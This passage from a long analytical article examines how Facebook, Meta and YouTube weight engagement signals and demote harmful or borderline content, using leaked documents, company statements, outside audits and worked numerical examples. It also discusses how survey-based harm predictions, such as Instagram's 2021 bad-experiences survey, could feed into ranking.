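Facebook rejected the newspapers' account. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, conceded that the subjects were serious and that people were right to hold the company to account. But Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterisation and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees. The spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. If so, some of the anger in the feed predates 2018, and comparing the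 feed before and after the launch would understate the overall effect of ranking by engagement.

### The angry reaction

From 2017 on, Facebook counted a reaction emoji, whether "love" or "angry", five times as much as a like, because it took the extra tap as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Users who followed his advice were unknowingly signaling that they wanted more such posts.

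Early on, an employee asked whether the weight would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A proposal to reduce the value of reactions failed at the last moment that year. According to a staff member, the company had chosen the cautious option, which was not to distinguish between emotions. Reactions were hard to interpret because people use the same symbol for different purposes. An employee noted in December 2019 that users in Myanmar took a "haha" under a serious post as an insult. But keeping all the weights equal still meant deciding that anger was worth as much as love.

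In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then to zero. A proposal dated 31 July shows that the team had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. An internal post on 15 September announced the cut to zero as part of changes planned for about 1 October. By then the other reactions were worth up to 2 points. The same changes removed deleted and single-character comments from the count, and a separate leaked note describes a plan to exclude bullying and engagement bait.

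After the change, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their level of activity on Facebook stayed the same. Nieman Lab relays these findings from the Washington Post's report on the documents. They are internal results without published figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the reductions were large. The unchanged activity suggests that the company had accepted the additional misinformation for three years without any benefit. Activity may have held steady because angry reactions were a very weak sign of whether somebody wanted to see similar posts, so ignoring them did not make the ranking worse.

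Facebook presented the episode as routine maintenance. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Post that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had an integrity team to limit the damage. This is a fair description of Goodhart's law, but the employee who asked about controversial posts had foreseen the problem from the weights themselves, before anyone could exploit them.

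### Why zero was not a penalty

Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero removes the reward for anger but doesn't penalize it. An example with invented probabilities and no multipliers for closeness shows how much difference this makes on the 2018 scale. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking an enraging post, a 2% chance of giving it an angry reaction and a 1% chance of leaving a significant comment. For a calm post, those chances are 10%, zero and 0.6%.

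If an angry reaction is worth 5 points, the enraging post scores 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.45 and the calm one scores 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28. If an angry reaction is worth nothing, the enraging post drops to 0.35 but still ranks higher, because most of its score comes from comments. The two posts would tie if an angry reaction had a weight of −3.5.

Facebook has since moved the weight of the angry reaction below zero. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, publishes a list of the predictions it uses to rank the feed. As of March 2026, the list includes the chance that the viewer will react angrily, which the system uses to reduce a post's distribution. Within about ten years, the angry reaction thus went from counting as much as five likes to counting against a post. The leaked documents show the earlier weight, and Meta's own list confirms the penalty. The size of the penalty isn't public.

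A penalty on anger can also demote news that angers people but that they may be glad to have learned, such as reports of a massacre, a corrupt official or a polluted river. A model that predicts the reaction can't distinguish anger at the post from anger at the events it describes. In 2021 a Facebook spokeswoman said the target was content with a disproportionate amount of angry reactions, which would spare posts that also attract a lot of sympathy. It isn't clear from the public list whether the formula uses such a proportion.

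### "Bad for the world"

Reactions are a by-product of people using the app. In 2020 Facebook also tried asking people directly to judge harm. The New York Times revealed the experiment, called "P(Bad for the World)", that November, and Input and Gizmodo summarised the report. Gizmodo has since published leaked documents, including one titled "How Much of News Feed is Good (or Bad) For The World?"

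Facebook first asked users in surveys whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate a post as bad if it had a large audience. This fits an employee's remark, quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, that ranking by engagement may favour problematic posts because they are often more engaging.

Surveys can cover only a tiny share of posts, so the team trained a model on the answers to estimate the probability (the P in the experiment's name) that users would call any given post bad for the world. The system ranked posts with high estimates lower in the feed. In the terms used earlier, the estimate is a judgement about the post, Q(j | p), but the category comes from users' opinions rather than the company's rules.

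In the first tests, the strict version of the demotion reduced how often people saw the targeted posts, as the team wanted. But people also opened the app less often and spent less time in it. Facebook then tried a less aggressive version, which had less effect on both, and launched that one. The summaries don't give figures for how much either version reduced views of harmful posts or visits to the app.

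Halving the strength of a demotion can remove its whole effect, because a feed sorts posts by score and a penalty that doesn't change the order does nothing. Facebook's actual formula isn't known, but suppose the system multiplies each score by 1 − k × P(bad), where k sets the strength of the demotion. A viral post has a score of 10 and a 60% chance of being bad for the world, and an ordinary post has a score of 6 and a 10% chance. With k = 1, the viral post drops to 4 and ranks below the ordinary post, which drops to 5.4. If k is halved to 0.5, the scores are 7 and 5.7, so the viral post still ranks first, as it would with no demotion.

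With k = 0.9, the viral post's score falls to 10 × 0.46 = 4.6 and the ordinary post's to 6 × 0.91 = 5.46, so the ordinary post ranks first. With k = 0.3, the scores are 8.2 and 5.82, and the viral post stays first. A weak demotion lowers the rank of bad posts that were only just ahead of the alternatives, but leaves the highest-scoring ones in place. If posts with the largest audience are the most likely to be bad, as the survey found, the posts left in place are the ones that matter most.

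The survey question had an advantage over the signals discussed so far because it let people object to a post that they enjoyed or that harmed somebody else. The classmates in the earlier example, who would not report a post ridiculing another pupil, might still admit in a survey that it did no good. But respondents had to guess at effects they couldn't observe. Supporters of rival parties will often disagree about what is bad for the world, and some respondents may have judged the event a post described instead of the post itself. Instagram's later survey of bad experiences asked people what had happened to them, which they are in a better position to know.

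### What the sessions guardrail did

In this experiment, the number of sessions served as a guardrail metric. The demotion worked as intended, but its effect on sessions limited how strong it could be. Suppose a strict version cuts views of bad posts by half and sessions by 0.2%, while a mild version cuts those views by 10% and leaves sessions unchanged. Under a rule that sessions must not fall, Facebook would choose the mild version even if the strict one cut those views by 90%, because the rule doesn't allow a reduction in harm to offset a drop in sessions.

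Facebook may have applied a softer rule that allowed a small loss in the metrics, since the weaker version only affected them less, according to Gizmodo's summary. The effect is similar as long as the company adjusts the demotion until the loss is acceptable. The remaining harm then depends on the size of the loss the company accepts as much as on the quality of the model.

Tracking sessions can expose mistakes, because people may open the app less if the model demotes posts they value. But sessions also fall when the model successfully demotes material that people find hard to leave alone, so a fall doesn't show whether the demotion was a mistake. To tell the two cases apart, a company could ask people in the test whether their feed had improved, and give their answers as much weight as sessions in the launch decision.

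In the long Facebook test mentioned earlier, users whose feeds had fewer quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years. If the strict demotion had worked the same way, the early loss of sessions would eventually have turned into a gain. This is possible, since the public accounts don't give the length of the experiment. But terms against clickbait and ad farms may have different effects from a demotion of posts that people find outrageous.

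Facebook's change to the angry reaction, by contrast, reduced harmful content without any loss of activity, so not every penalty involves the same trade-off between harm and engagement. A guardrail on sessions will allow the changes that don't reduce sessions and block or weaken the others. Over many launches, the harmful material that remains in the feed is the material that people come back for.

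Guardrails can also protect against harm. Facebook's researchers credited MSI with gains in interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent. If the company had also required that survey measures of negative content in the feed not get worse, the concerns of late 2018 might have come up before the launch. A short test on a subset of users might still have missed them, because political parties and publishers took months to adapt and such a test would have given them no reason to.

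In the same weeks, after the US election in November 2020, Facebook also gave more weight to its news ecosystem quality scores, internal ratings of publishers. This moved established news sources up the feed. Employees asked whether the change could stay, but Guy Rosen, who led Facebook's integrity work, told the Times that there had never been a plan to make it permanent.

### Demotions on paper and in operation

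Meta's published guidelines on what it demotes (Meta, 2024) list clickbait and engagement bait, links to sites that are slow, broken or covered with ads, comments that people repeatedly copy and paste, unoriginal material, videos that abuse the format, and posts by creators who repeatedly break the rules. Most of these categories concern quality. The list has no separate category for insults or bullying, but Meta's ranking signals include the likelihood that a post violates any of its rules, which cover bullying.

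Users can strengthen many of these demotions in their settings, leave them as they are or turn them off. This makes sense for clickbait, because the person who chooses also bears the consequences. It works less well when a post harms someone other than the viewer. For example, a person who turns off a demotion may see more posts that ridicule a neighbour, who has no say in that choice.

The leaked documents suggest that the system was less reliable than the guidelines imply. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that demotions of political content weren't working. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the average post scores a few hundred points, so Facebook would have to cut the billion-point scores mentioned earlier in half 22 times to bring them below 300.

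*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2021 internal warning that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because the system relied on web addresses. Employees also reported that demotions disproportionately affected posts about Palestine, and they discussed how to measure the "collateral damage" to viewers who miss posts they would have wanted to see.

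Heath (2022), in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months*, an article for The Verge, reported on an internal account of how demotions had failed for months. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was distributing posts from repeat offenders that it should have demoted, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. It also failed to demote some posts that probably contained nudity or violence. The surge subsided and returned several times until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They traced it to a 2019 change that had caused no noticeable problems before October 2021.

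The internal account was leaked, but Meta confirmed its main point. A spokesman said the company had found inconsistencies in its demotions on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said the company had found and fixed a software bug, and he denied any meaningful long-term effect. His statement is compatible with the leaked account if the peaks were short.

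A fault of this kind is hard to see from outside. Anybody can find and complain about a post that a platform failed to delete, but a post it failed to demote looks the same and only its audience changes, which the platform alone can measure. Even Facebook's engineers could not find the cause at first. Outside researchers can rerank the posts in volunteers' browsers, but they can't learn from this whether the company's own penalties are switched on.

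### The changes since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. He also wrote that Meta had been demoting too many posts because its systems predicted they might break the rules. It was ending most of these demotions and would require greater confidence in the prediction for the rest.

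Dropping a demotion sets its penalty vⱼ in the formula to zero, so a post that the classifier rates as likely harassment is ranked on engagement alone. Requiring greater confidence keeps the penalty but applies it to fewer posts. If the cut-off rose from 60% to 90%, for instance, a post with an estimate of 80% would lose its penalty.

Kaplan based his case on mistakes, estimating that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. That is a serious error rate for deletion, but it does not apply directly to demotion, which exists partly so that a platform can act on weaker evidence with less harm to the author. A higher cut-off spares more innocent posts from demotion, but also more harmful ones. Kaplan did not estimate how many harmful posts would escape demotion, or list the demotions Meta would end.

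In the United States, the move to Community Notes also removed a ranking penalty. Facebook used to reduce the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but Meta said in March 2025 that notes would not have this effect.

Meta kept the demotion system. As of March 2026, its description of the Facebook feed still includes predictions of whether a post is problematic and should get less distribution, as well as the setting that lets users adjust these demotions. A rating of "false" by a fact-checking partner is still on the list of signals. This fits Kaplan's announcement, which ended the fact-checking programme only in the United States. Meta says the details may change and does not publish the cut-offs, and the list of signals doesn't show how many of the demotions for suspected violations remain.

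The same description gives some idea of how penalties and rewards compare. Meta says the feed uses more than 100 prediction models and sorts the main ones into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The first group, which it uses most often, includes the chance that a viewer will "meaningfully interact" with a post, a measure derived from MSI, and the number of further comments the post will attract if the viewer comments on it or shares it. The second group includes predictions of whether the viewer will hide the post, react angrily to it or find it worth their time. The prediction of whether the viewer will report the post is in the third group.

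On X, by contrast, a predicted report has the largest weight in the published list. The comparison is loose, because a prediction that the feed rarely uses may still count heavily when it is used. But the comments that a Facebook post is expected to attract by starting an argument can raise its score while the anger it is expected to cause lowers it, and nobody outside Meta can work out which effect is larger without the weights.

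## YouTube: demoting borderline videos and predicting satisfaction

YouTube had already been using viewer surveys in its recommendations for several years when Facebook tested its survey-based demotion in 2020. But YouTube asked viewers whether a video had satisfied them, not whether it was bad for the world. People can be satisfied with a video that misleads or harms them, so in 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which it identifies with the help of human evaluators and a classifier.

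### From clicks to star ratings

In its early days YouTube recommended the most popular videos to everyone. In 2012 it turned to watch time to counter the clickbait described earlier. Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the system for more than a decade, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, but that the company thought it more important to give viewers value.

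But people also spend time on videos they later regret watching. Goodrow's example is staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. According to a spokeswoman cited in Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". It gauged satisfaction from signals such as surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

The survey asks viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars. YouTube counts the time people spent on videos they gave four or five stars and calls it "valued watchtime". Time spent on lower-rated videos adds nothing, so a video that bored someone counts the same as one that frightened or humiliated them. YouTube asks people why they gave a low rating, but Goodrow doesn't mention whether a disturbing video is penalized more than a dull one.

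### Predicting the missing answers

Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has and predicts how everyone else would respond. It tests the model by comparing the predictions with survey answers that were left out of the training data.

In two papers about a large, unnamed commercial recommender, Google researchers explain how such a model can work, though the papers may not describe YouTube's own settings. The first, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), reports that people answered only about 2% of surveys and were more likely to answer when they were satisfied. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore overestimate how satisfied people are.

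To correct for this, the researchers also trained the model to estimate the probability that a person will answer, and weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability. Suppose the platform surveys 10,000 frequent viewers and 10,000 occasional viewers. Of the frequent viewers, 80% are satisfied and 3% answer; of the occasional viewers, 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. If satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer, the platform receives 300 answers from frequent viewers, 240 of them satisfied, and 100 from occasional viewers, 40 of them satisfied. Satisfied viewers gave 70% of these answers, but they make up only 60% of everyone surveyed. Weighting the frequent viewers' answers by 1/0.03 and the occasional viewers' by 1/0.01 gives the correct 60%.

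In a live test, ranking with the corrected predictions reduced dissatisfying experiences, especially among people who rarely answer surveys. But the correction only accounts for differences in response rates that the model can predict from a person's profile, the video and the situation. If the model has identical data on two occasional viewers and the upset one closes the app without answering, the other's answer counts for both. The researchers also capped the weights to keep training stable, which leaves some of the bias in place.

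The second paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), adds predicted satisfaction to the reward of a system trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which choices bring the highest total reward. The reward is the engagement an item received multiplied by the predicted probability that it satisfied the user. Suppose one video has 10 points of engagement and a 60% chance of satisfying the viewer, while another has 5 points and a 90% chance. Their rewards are 6 and 4.5, so the video less likely to satisfy the viewer still gets the larger reward because its engagement is higher. The researchers got better results when they set the reward to zero for any item with a probability below 75%, which would reduce the first video's reward to zero.

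The researchers tested this version for over a month in one of the programs that propose candidates, without changing the final ranking model. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, although the satisfaction model hadn't been trained on either. The effects are small, but other programs also proposed candidates, and the ranking model could still rank this program's candidates low.

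The predictions have weaknesses that can be hard to see in these averages. Time spent on an item considerably improved the predictions, so the model partly reintroduces watch time. Information about the user alone predicted the answers as well as all the information about the item did. Some people may rate everything generously, and knowing this doesn't help a system choose between two videos for the same person. Answers are still scarce, and according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), most existing methods still rely on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or training with old data.

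### How YouTube decides that a video is borderline

Even perfect predictions of satisfaction could lead YouTube to recommend videos it doesn't want to recommend. Goodrow's example is flat-earth videos, which some viewers may say they are very satisfied with. In January 2019 YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change would affect less than 1% of the content on YouTube. People could still find the videos by searching or watch them on channels they subscribed to.

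YouTube had used its recommender this way before. In 2011 it built classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations, and in 2015 it began demoting sensationalist tabloid content. But misinformation is harder for software to recognise than nudity. Gizmodo also found it unclear how YouTube defined "borderline" and who made that decision.

YouTube described the procedure that December in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. External evaluators around the world watch a sample of videos and judge them by public guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. The evaluators consider, among other things, whether the content is inaccurate, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score and trains models to reproduce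 the evaluators' judgements. The models check hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and the recommender demotes any video they classify as borderline.

The classifier supplies Q(j | p) in the earlier formula. The evaluators have guidelines and sometimes expertise, which Facebook's survey respondents lacked. But they don't know the people in a video, so they can miss bullying, like the harassment classifiers described earlier. YouTube's public examples of borderline videos are all about misinformation.

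Borderline videos are rare, which also makes mistaken demotions likely. Suppose 10,000 out of a million videos are borderline, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 9,000 borderline videos and 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of the demoted videos are harmless. These error rates are invented, and YouTube's statements about the system don't include the real ones or how far a demoted video falls.

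### What the 70% figure measures

In December 2019 YouTube said that over 30 changes to its recommendations had reduced US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation from "non-subscribed recommendations" by 70% on average. It compared the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October with the level in January, when it first took action.

The phrase refers to recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. The headline of Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of 'borderline content'* (2019) wrongly attributes the decline to "non-subscribers". In a later handout on how it recommends videos, YouTube claimed a 70% drop in watch time on "non-subscribed, recommended content", leaving out the word "borderline". Read literally, this would mean that most recommendations of unfamiliar channels had stopped working.

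The 70% figure leaves out watch time from searches, subscriptions and links on other sites. YouTube said that by 2021 borderline videos got most of their views from sources other than these recommendations. The figure is also an average change over most of a year, with no comparison group that kept the old recommendations, so changes in the news or in what people uploaded may have contributed to it.

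The figure also depends on which videos YouTube counted as borderline. If YouTube used the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the result, the figure would leave out any borderline videos the classifier missed. Suppose the classifier detected 100 hours of borderline viewing in January and missed another 50. If the detected viewing fell to 30 hours and the rest didn't change, YouTube would report a 70% fall, but the real fall, from 150 hours to 80, would be 47%. The gap would be larger if uploaders learned to avoid the features the classifier detects.

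Outsiders could not check any of this. They would have needed a list of the videos YouTube classified as borderline, the watch time of each by source, and a sample of other videos to check for borderline ones it had missed. YouTube's announcement included none of these. The company said it was exploring ways to bring in external researchers.

In 2021 Goodrow said YouTube aimed to keep views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. That would allow up to five million such views in every billion. The target may have been easy to meet, since YouTube had already put borderline content from all sources at a fraction of 1% of what people watched in the United States in 2019. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one is a share of views and the other is apparently a share of watch time.

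Goodrow also disputed that borderline content is especially engaging. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid content, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no limits. On Facebook, by contrast, people opened the app less often after the strict demotion. But tabloid content isn't the same as misinformation, and Goodrow's other evidence, that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the earth is round, is weaker. YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for more than two years by then, which would itself reduce their views.

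### What outside audits have found

Auditors can record what YouTube recommends to volunteers or to test accounts, but they can't see how much everyone else watches. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to use a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to report videos they regretted watching. According to Pollack Media's *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen*, 1,662 people submitted 3,362 reports. The Daily Dot reported that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret recommended videos than videos they had searched for.

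Regret is a form of user-reported harm, and it covers videos that no YouTube evaluator would call borderline. But the volunteers chose to take part, and people may regret a video they searched for less because they picked it themselves. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* also found that the rate of regret was 60% higher in countries where English isn't the primary language. Two plausible explanations are that the volunteers differed between countries and that YouTube's classifiers were weaker in other languages, since it started demoting borderline videos in the United States and extended this to other English-speaking markets first.

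For a 2026 audit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts for fictitious 13-year-old girls in the EU, Britain and the United States. Its researchers used them to watch videos about dieting and body image, and recorded what YouTube recommended next. One in nine recommended videos related to eating disorders, down from one in three in the group's 2024 test, according to 444.

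The Hungarian news site 444 drew on the BBC's coverage for its report, *Még mindig dobál extrém soványságot idealizáló videókat a tinédzserek elé* (2026). YouTube decided in 2023 to restrict content about anorexia, but the figure was still high in 2024, so most of the improvement must have come after that.

The audit shows what can happen to a girl who has already watched diet videos, but it can't measure how many real girls this happens to. It also reveals a weakness in predicting satisfaction. A teenager drawn to videos that idealise extreme thinness may watch them to the end and never press "dislike", so both her behaviour and her ratings could suggest that she wants more.

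Court cases are another source of evidence. KGI's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compares what YouTube told EU regulators about its risks in 2025 with internal documents from US litigation. Such documents can show what a company measured and how it weighed safety against growth, which test accounts can't show.

### Mozilla's test of the feedback buttons

YouTube also lets viewers object to a recommendation. Mozilla ran a randomised experiment to find out how much this helps and published it in 2022. Its report, *Does This Button Work?*, draws on data from 22,722 volunteers and a survey of 2,757 participants. The volunteers shared 567,880,195 recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022).

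Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an experiment in which an extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. For one randomly chosen group, pressing the button sent YouTube nothing. For each of four other groups, it sent a different signal: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". The researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, marking a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. A model trained on these judgements estimated the similarity of the remaining pairs.

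In the group that sent no feedback, about 2.3% of all pairs were bad. The table combines this rate with the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented, from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

| Feedback sent | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad pairs left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 20 |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 20 |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% | 16 |
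| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 13 |

The percentages in the last column are only a rough guide, because Mozilla calculated them from the pairs its assistants had judged, which weren't representative of all recommendations. The rate per pair may also understate how serious the problem feels to users, because someone who has rejected 20 videos has 20 pairs for every new recommendation, and any of those pairs may be bad.

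According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube objected that Mozilla's method doesn't account for how the controls actually work. The objection is partly fair, because "Don't recommend channel" is supposed to stop only one channel, but Mozilla also counted similar videos from other channels as failures. A person who dislikes one cooking video may still want to see others. The button did better when judged only on the rejected channel, whose share of recommendations fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

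But the objection is about what should count as a bad recommendation. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, because assignment was random, and it doesn't explain why rejected channels kept appearing at all. Mozilla acknowledges that some people may have returned to a rejected channel through a search, but thinks this unlikely to explain every case. Mozilla also concludes that YouTube isn't really interested in what users want. This goes beyond the data, which show how recommendations changed, not why YouTube designed the controls this way.

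### Whether a dislike is evidence of harm

The experiment measured how strongly YouTube responds to a click, but not why people click. A weak response to "not interested" may be sensible, because the click is ambiguous. According to PPC Land, YouTube lets people on televisions and game consoles explain the click by choosing "I've already watched this video" or "I don't like this video". Neither answer means that the video did any harm, and someone who chose the first may have enjoyed it.

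The number of clicks also depends on the design of the button. Participants who saw Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people clicked extremely often. Among participants with no more than 50 clicks, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. A platform that counted such clicks as harm would have recorded about twice as much harm after adding the button, even if the videos were no worse.

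Many of Mozilla's survey respondents believed that the buttons do nothing, and people who believe this may also stop pressing them. The remaining clicks would then come mainly from persistent or unusually annoyed users, and a model trained on those clicks would learn little about everyone else.

Dislikes and dismissals still carry some information, since both fell in Google's test when the system optimised for satisfaction. A platform can reasonably use them to rank similar videos lower in the feed of the person who clicked. It needs more evidence to demote a video for everyone, because a click doesn't show whether the video was cruel or dull. To measure harm, the platform would have to ask people what happened to them.

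### What YouTube says now

YouTube tells creators that its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. As of February 2026, YouTube lists survey answers and "not interested" clicks among the signals it uses. PPC Land quoted Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes.

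It is less clear whether YouTube still demotes borderline videos. YouTube still described the demotion on its website in June 2025, and the handout with the 70% figure was still online that November. But the word "borderline" doesn't appear in the June 2026 version of YouTube's *Recommendations*, its public explanation of the system. YouTube writes there that it considers a channel's reputation and quality, and that external evaluators help it understand "how an average viewer might perceive the content".

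The missing word doesn't prove that YouTube has stopped demoting such videos, since it may have kept the system and changed only the description. If the new wording reflects a change in the evaluators' task, that change matters for harm, because an average viewer may see nothing wrong with a diet video that is dangerous for a girl with an eating disorder.

YouTube has also relaxed some of its rules on removal. It used to remove a video if more than a quarter of its content potentially broke the rules, but it raised this threshold to half for videos in the public interest, according to a June 2025 New York Times report relayed in Boston University's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation*. In December 2025 YouTube set out its criteria for such exceptions in more detail (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).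 These changes leave more questionable videos on the site, where only the recommender can limit their audience.

Meanwhile, YouTube has been working on penalties for low-quality content. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube is testing viewer surveys to identify "AI slop", cheap videos mass-produced with AI, and that some creators who don't show their faces say the crackdown hurts them too. In October 2026 YouTube announced that it would reduce the reach of channels that mainly re-upload other people's short videos. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube To Cut Reach Of Channels Reposting Barely Changed Clips* notes that the announcement doesn't show channels where to check whether their reach has been cut, whereas Instagram lets creators look up their status and appeal.

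## Predicting the harms users report in surveys

The most direct way to find out whether a post harmed somebody is to ask them. A platform could put the question to a sample of viewers, train a model on their answers, and estimate the chance that any given viewer would report a bad experience from any given post. It would then subtract this estimate, times a weight, from the ranking score:

score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p) − v × H(u, p)

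H(u, p) is the predicted probability that viewer u, if asked, would call post p a bad experience, and v is the weight. Facebook's "bad for the world" model also learned from survey answers, but it gave each post the same estimate for every viewer. H(u, p) varies between viewers, so a diet video could keep its place in most feeds but rank lower in the feed of a girl who finds such videos distressing.

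### From an answer to a penalty

The survey should cover a random sample of views, because people who press a report button aren't typical users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small share of users often accounts for most of a platform's engagement, and that people can game both engagement and feedback buttons. A random survey is harder to manipulate because people can't volunteer for it.

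But a random sample contains few harmful views. Suppose 2% of views do harm, the platform asks about a million randomly chosen views, and 2% of people answer, as in Google's study of satisfaction surveys. The platform gets 20,000 answers, of which only about 400 describe harm. That is very few examples for a model that has to recognise bullying, self-harm and envy in dozens of languages. The platform can ask more often about posts its classifiers already suspect, and give those answers less weight to keep its estimate of the overall harm rate accurate. But the data will still contain few examples of harm from posts that no classifier suspects.

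Non-response is a worse problem in a harm survey than in a satisfaction survey, because the harm may stop people from answering. In Instagram's survey of bad experiences, closing the app was the second most common reaction to one. Suppose a post type harms 1,000 of its 50,000 viewers, and 1% of the harmed viewers answer the survey but 2% of the others do. The platform would get 10 reports of harm among 990 answers and estimate that the post type harms about 1% of viewers, when it actually harms 2%. The platform could ask at the start of the next visit instead, but people would remember less by then, and those who never return wouldn't see the question.

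The platform also has to link each answer to a post. This is impossible when a survey asks about the past week, because the respondent may have seen thousands of posts. Asking about a single post solves this but misses harm that builds up over many posts. A teenager may know that a week of fitness videos made her feel worse about her body and still answer "no" about every one of them. Meta still could not link answers to particular posts in early 2021, when the team behind TRIPS, its regular survey of bad experiences on Facebook and Instagram, listed this as a goal for the next two years (Bejar, 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*).

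The weight v sets how much engagement the platform will give up to avoid one bad experience. Suppose one post scores 0.60 on engagement and has a 4% chance of upsetting the viewer, and another scores 0.50 and has a 1% chance. The second post ranks first once v exceeds 0.10 ÷ 0.03, or about 3.3. If a like has a weight of 1, this means the platform gives up more than three likes to avoid one bad experience. The survey answers don't determine v, so someone at the company has to choose it, perhaps after launch experiments with several values.

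To test whether the penalty works, a platform needs a holdout group that keeps the ranking without the penalty. Both groups should also answer some questions that were not used to train the model. Otherwise the platform may only learn that its model has become good at avoiding posts that prompt one particular answer. The groups also have to be large, because detecting a fall from 10% to 9% in the share of users who report a problem takes about 13,500 answers from each group by the usual statistical standards.

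### Instagram's survey of 2021

Arturo Bejar led the engineering of Facebook's safety tools from 2009 to 2015. He told a US Senate subcommittee that he came back in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, after his teenage daughter and her friends had repeatedly faced unwanted sexual advances and harassment (Bejar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*). He and his colleagues then developed a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

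The survey ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the sample at almost 240,000 users, while Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives 270,000 responses. A slide deck by Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, explains the method. The survey covered 22 problems and asked each person about five of them, chosen at random. For each problem, people could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. Those who reported a recent problem then answered questions about one such experience, including where on Instagram it happened, how they felt and whether they knew the other person.

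51.6% of respondents reported at least one problem from the past week. The 22 problems in the survey include some that a harm penalty isn't meant to prevent, such as app crashes, too many ads and the feeling that too few people see one's posts. But each person was asked about only five of the 22, so the share who had experienced at least one must have been higher than 51.6%.

The best-known results concern users aged 13 to 15, and the figures that first circulated were too high. In October 2021 Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg that 24.4% of this age group had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. He later explained that the percentages by age covered only people who had reported at least one problem. The researchers corrected the figure to 13%, probably by multiplying 24.4% by the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had reported a problem, which was 54.1% according to the deck. The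 same calculation gives rough corrections for the other two figures in the email.

| Experience in the past seven days, ages 13–15 | Figure in the email | Share of the whole age group |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% (corrected by the researchers) |
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | about 12% (estimate) |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | about 21% (estimate) |

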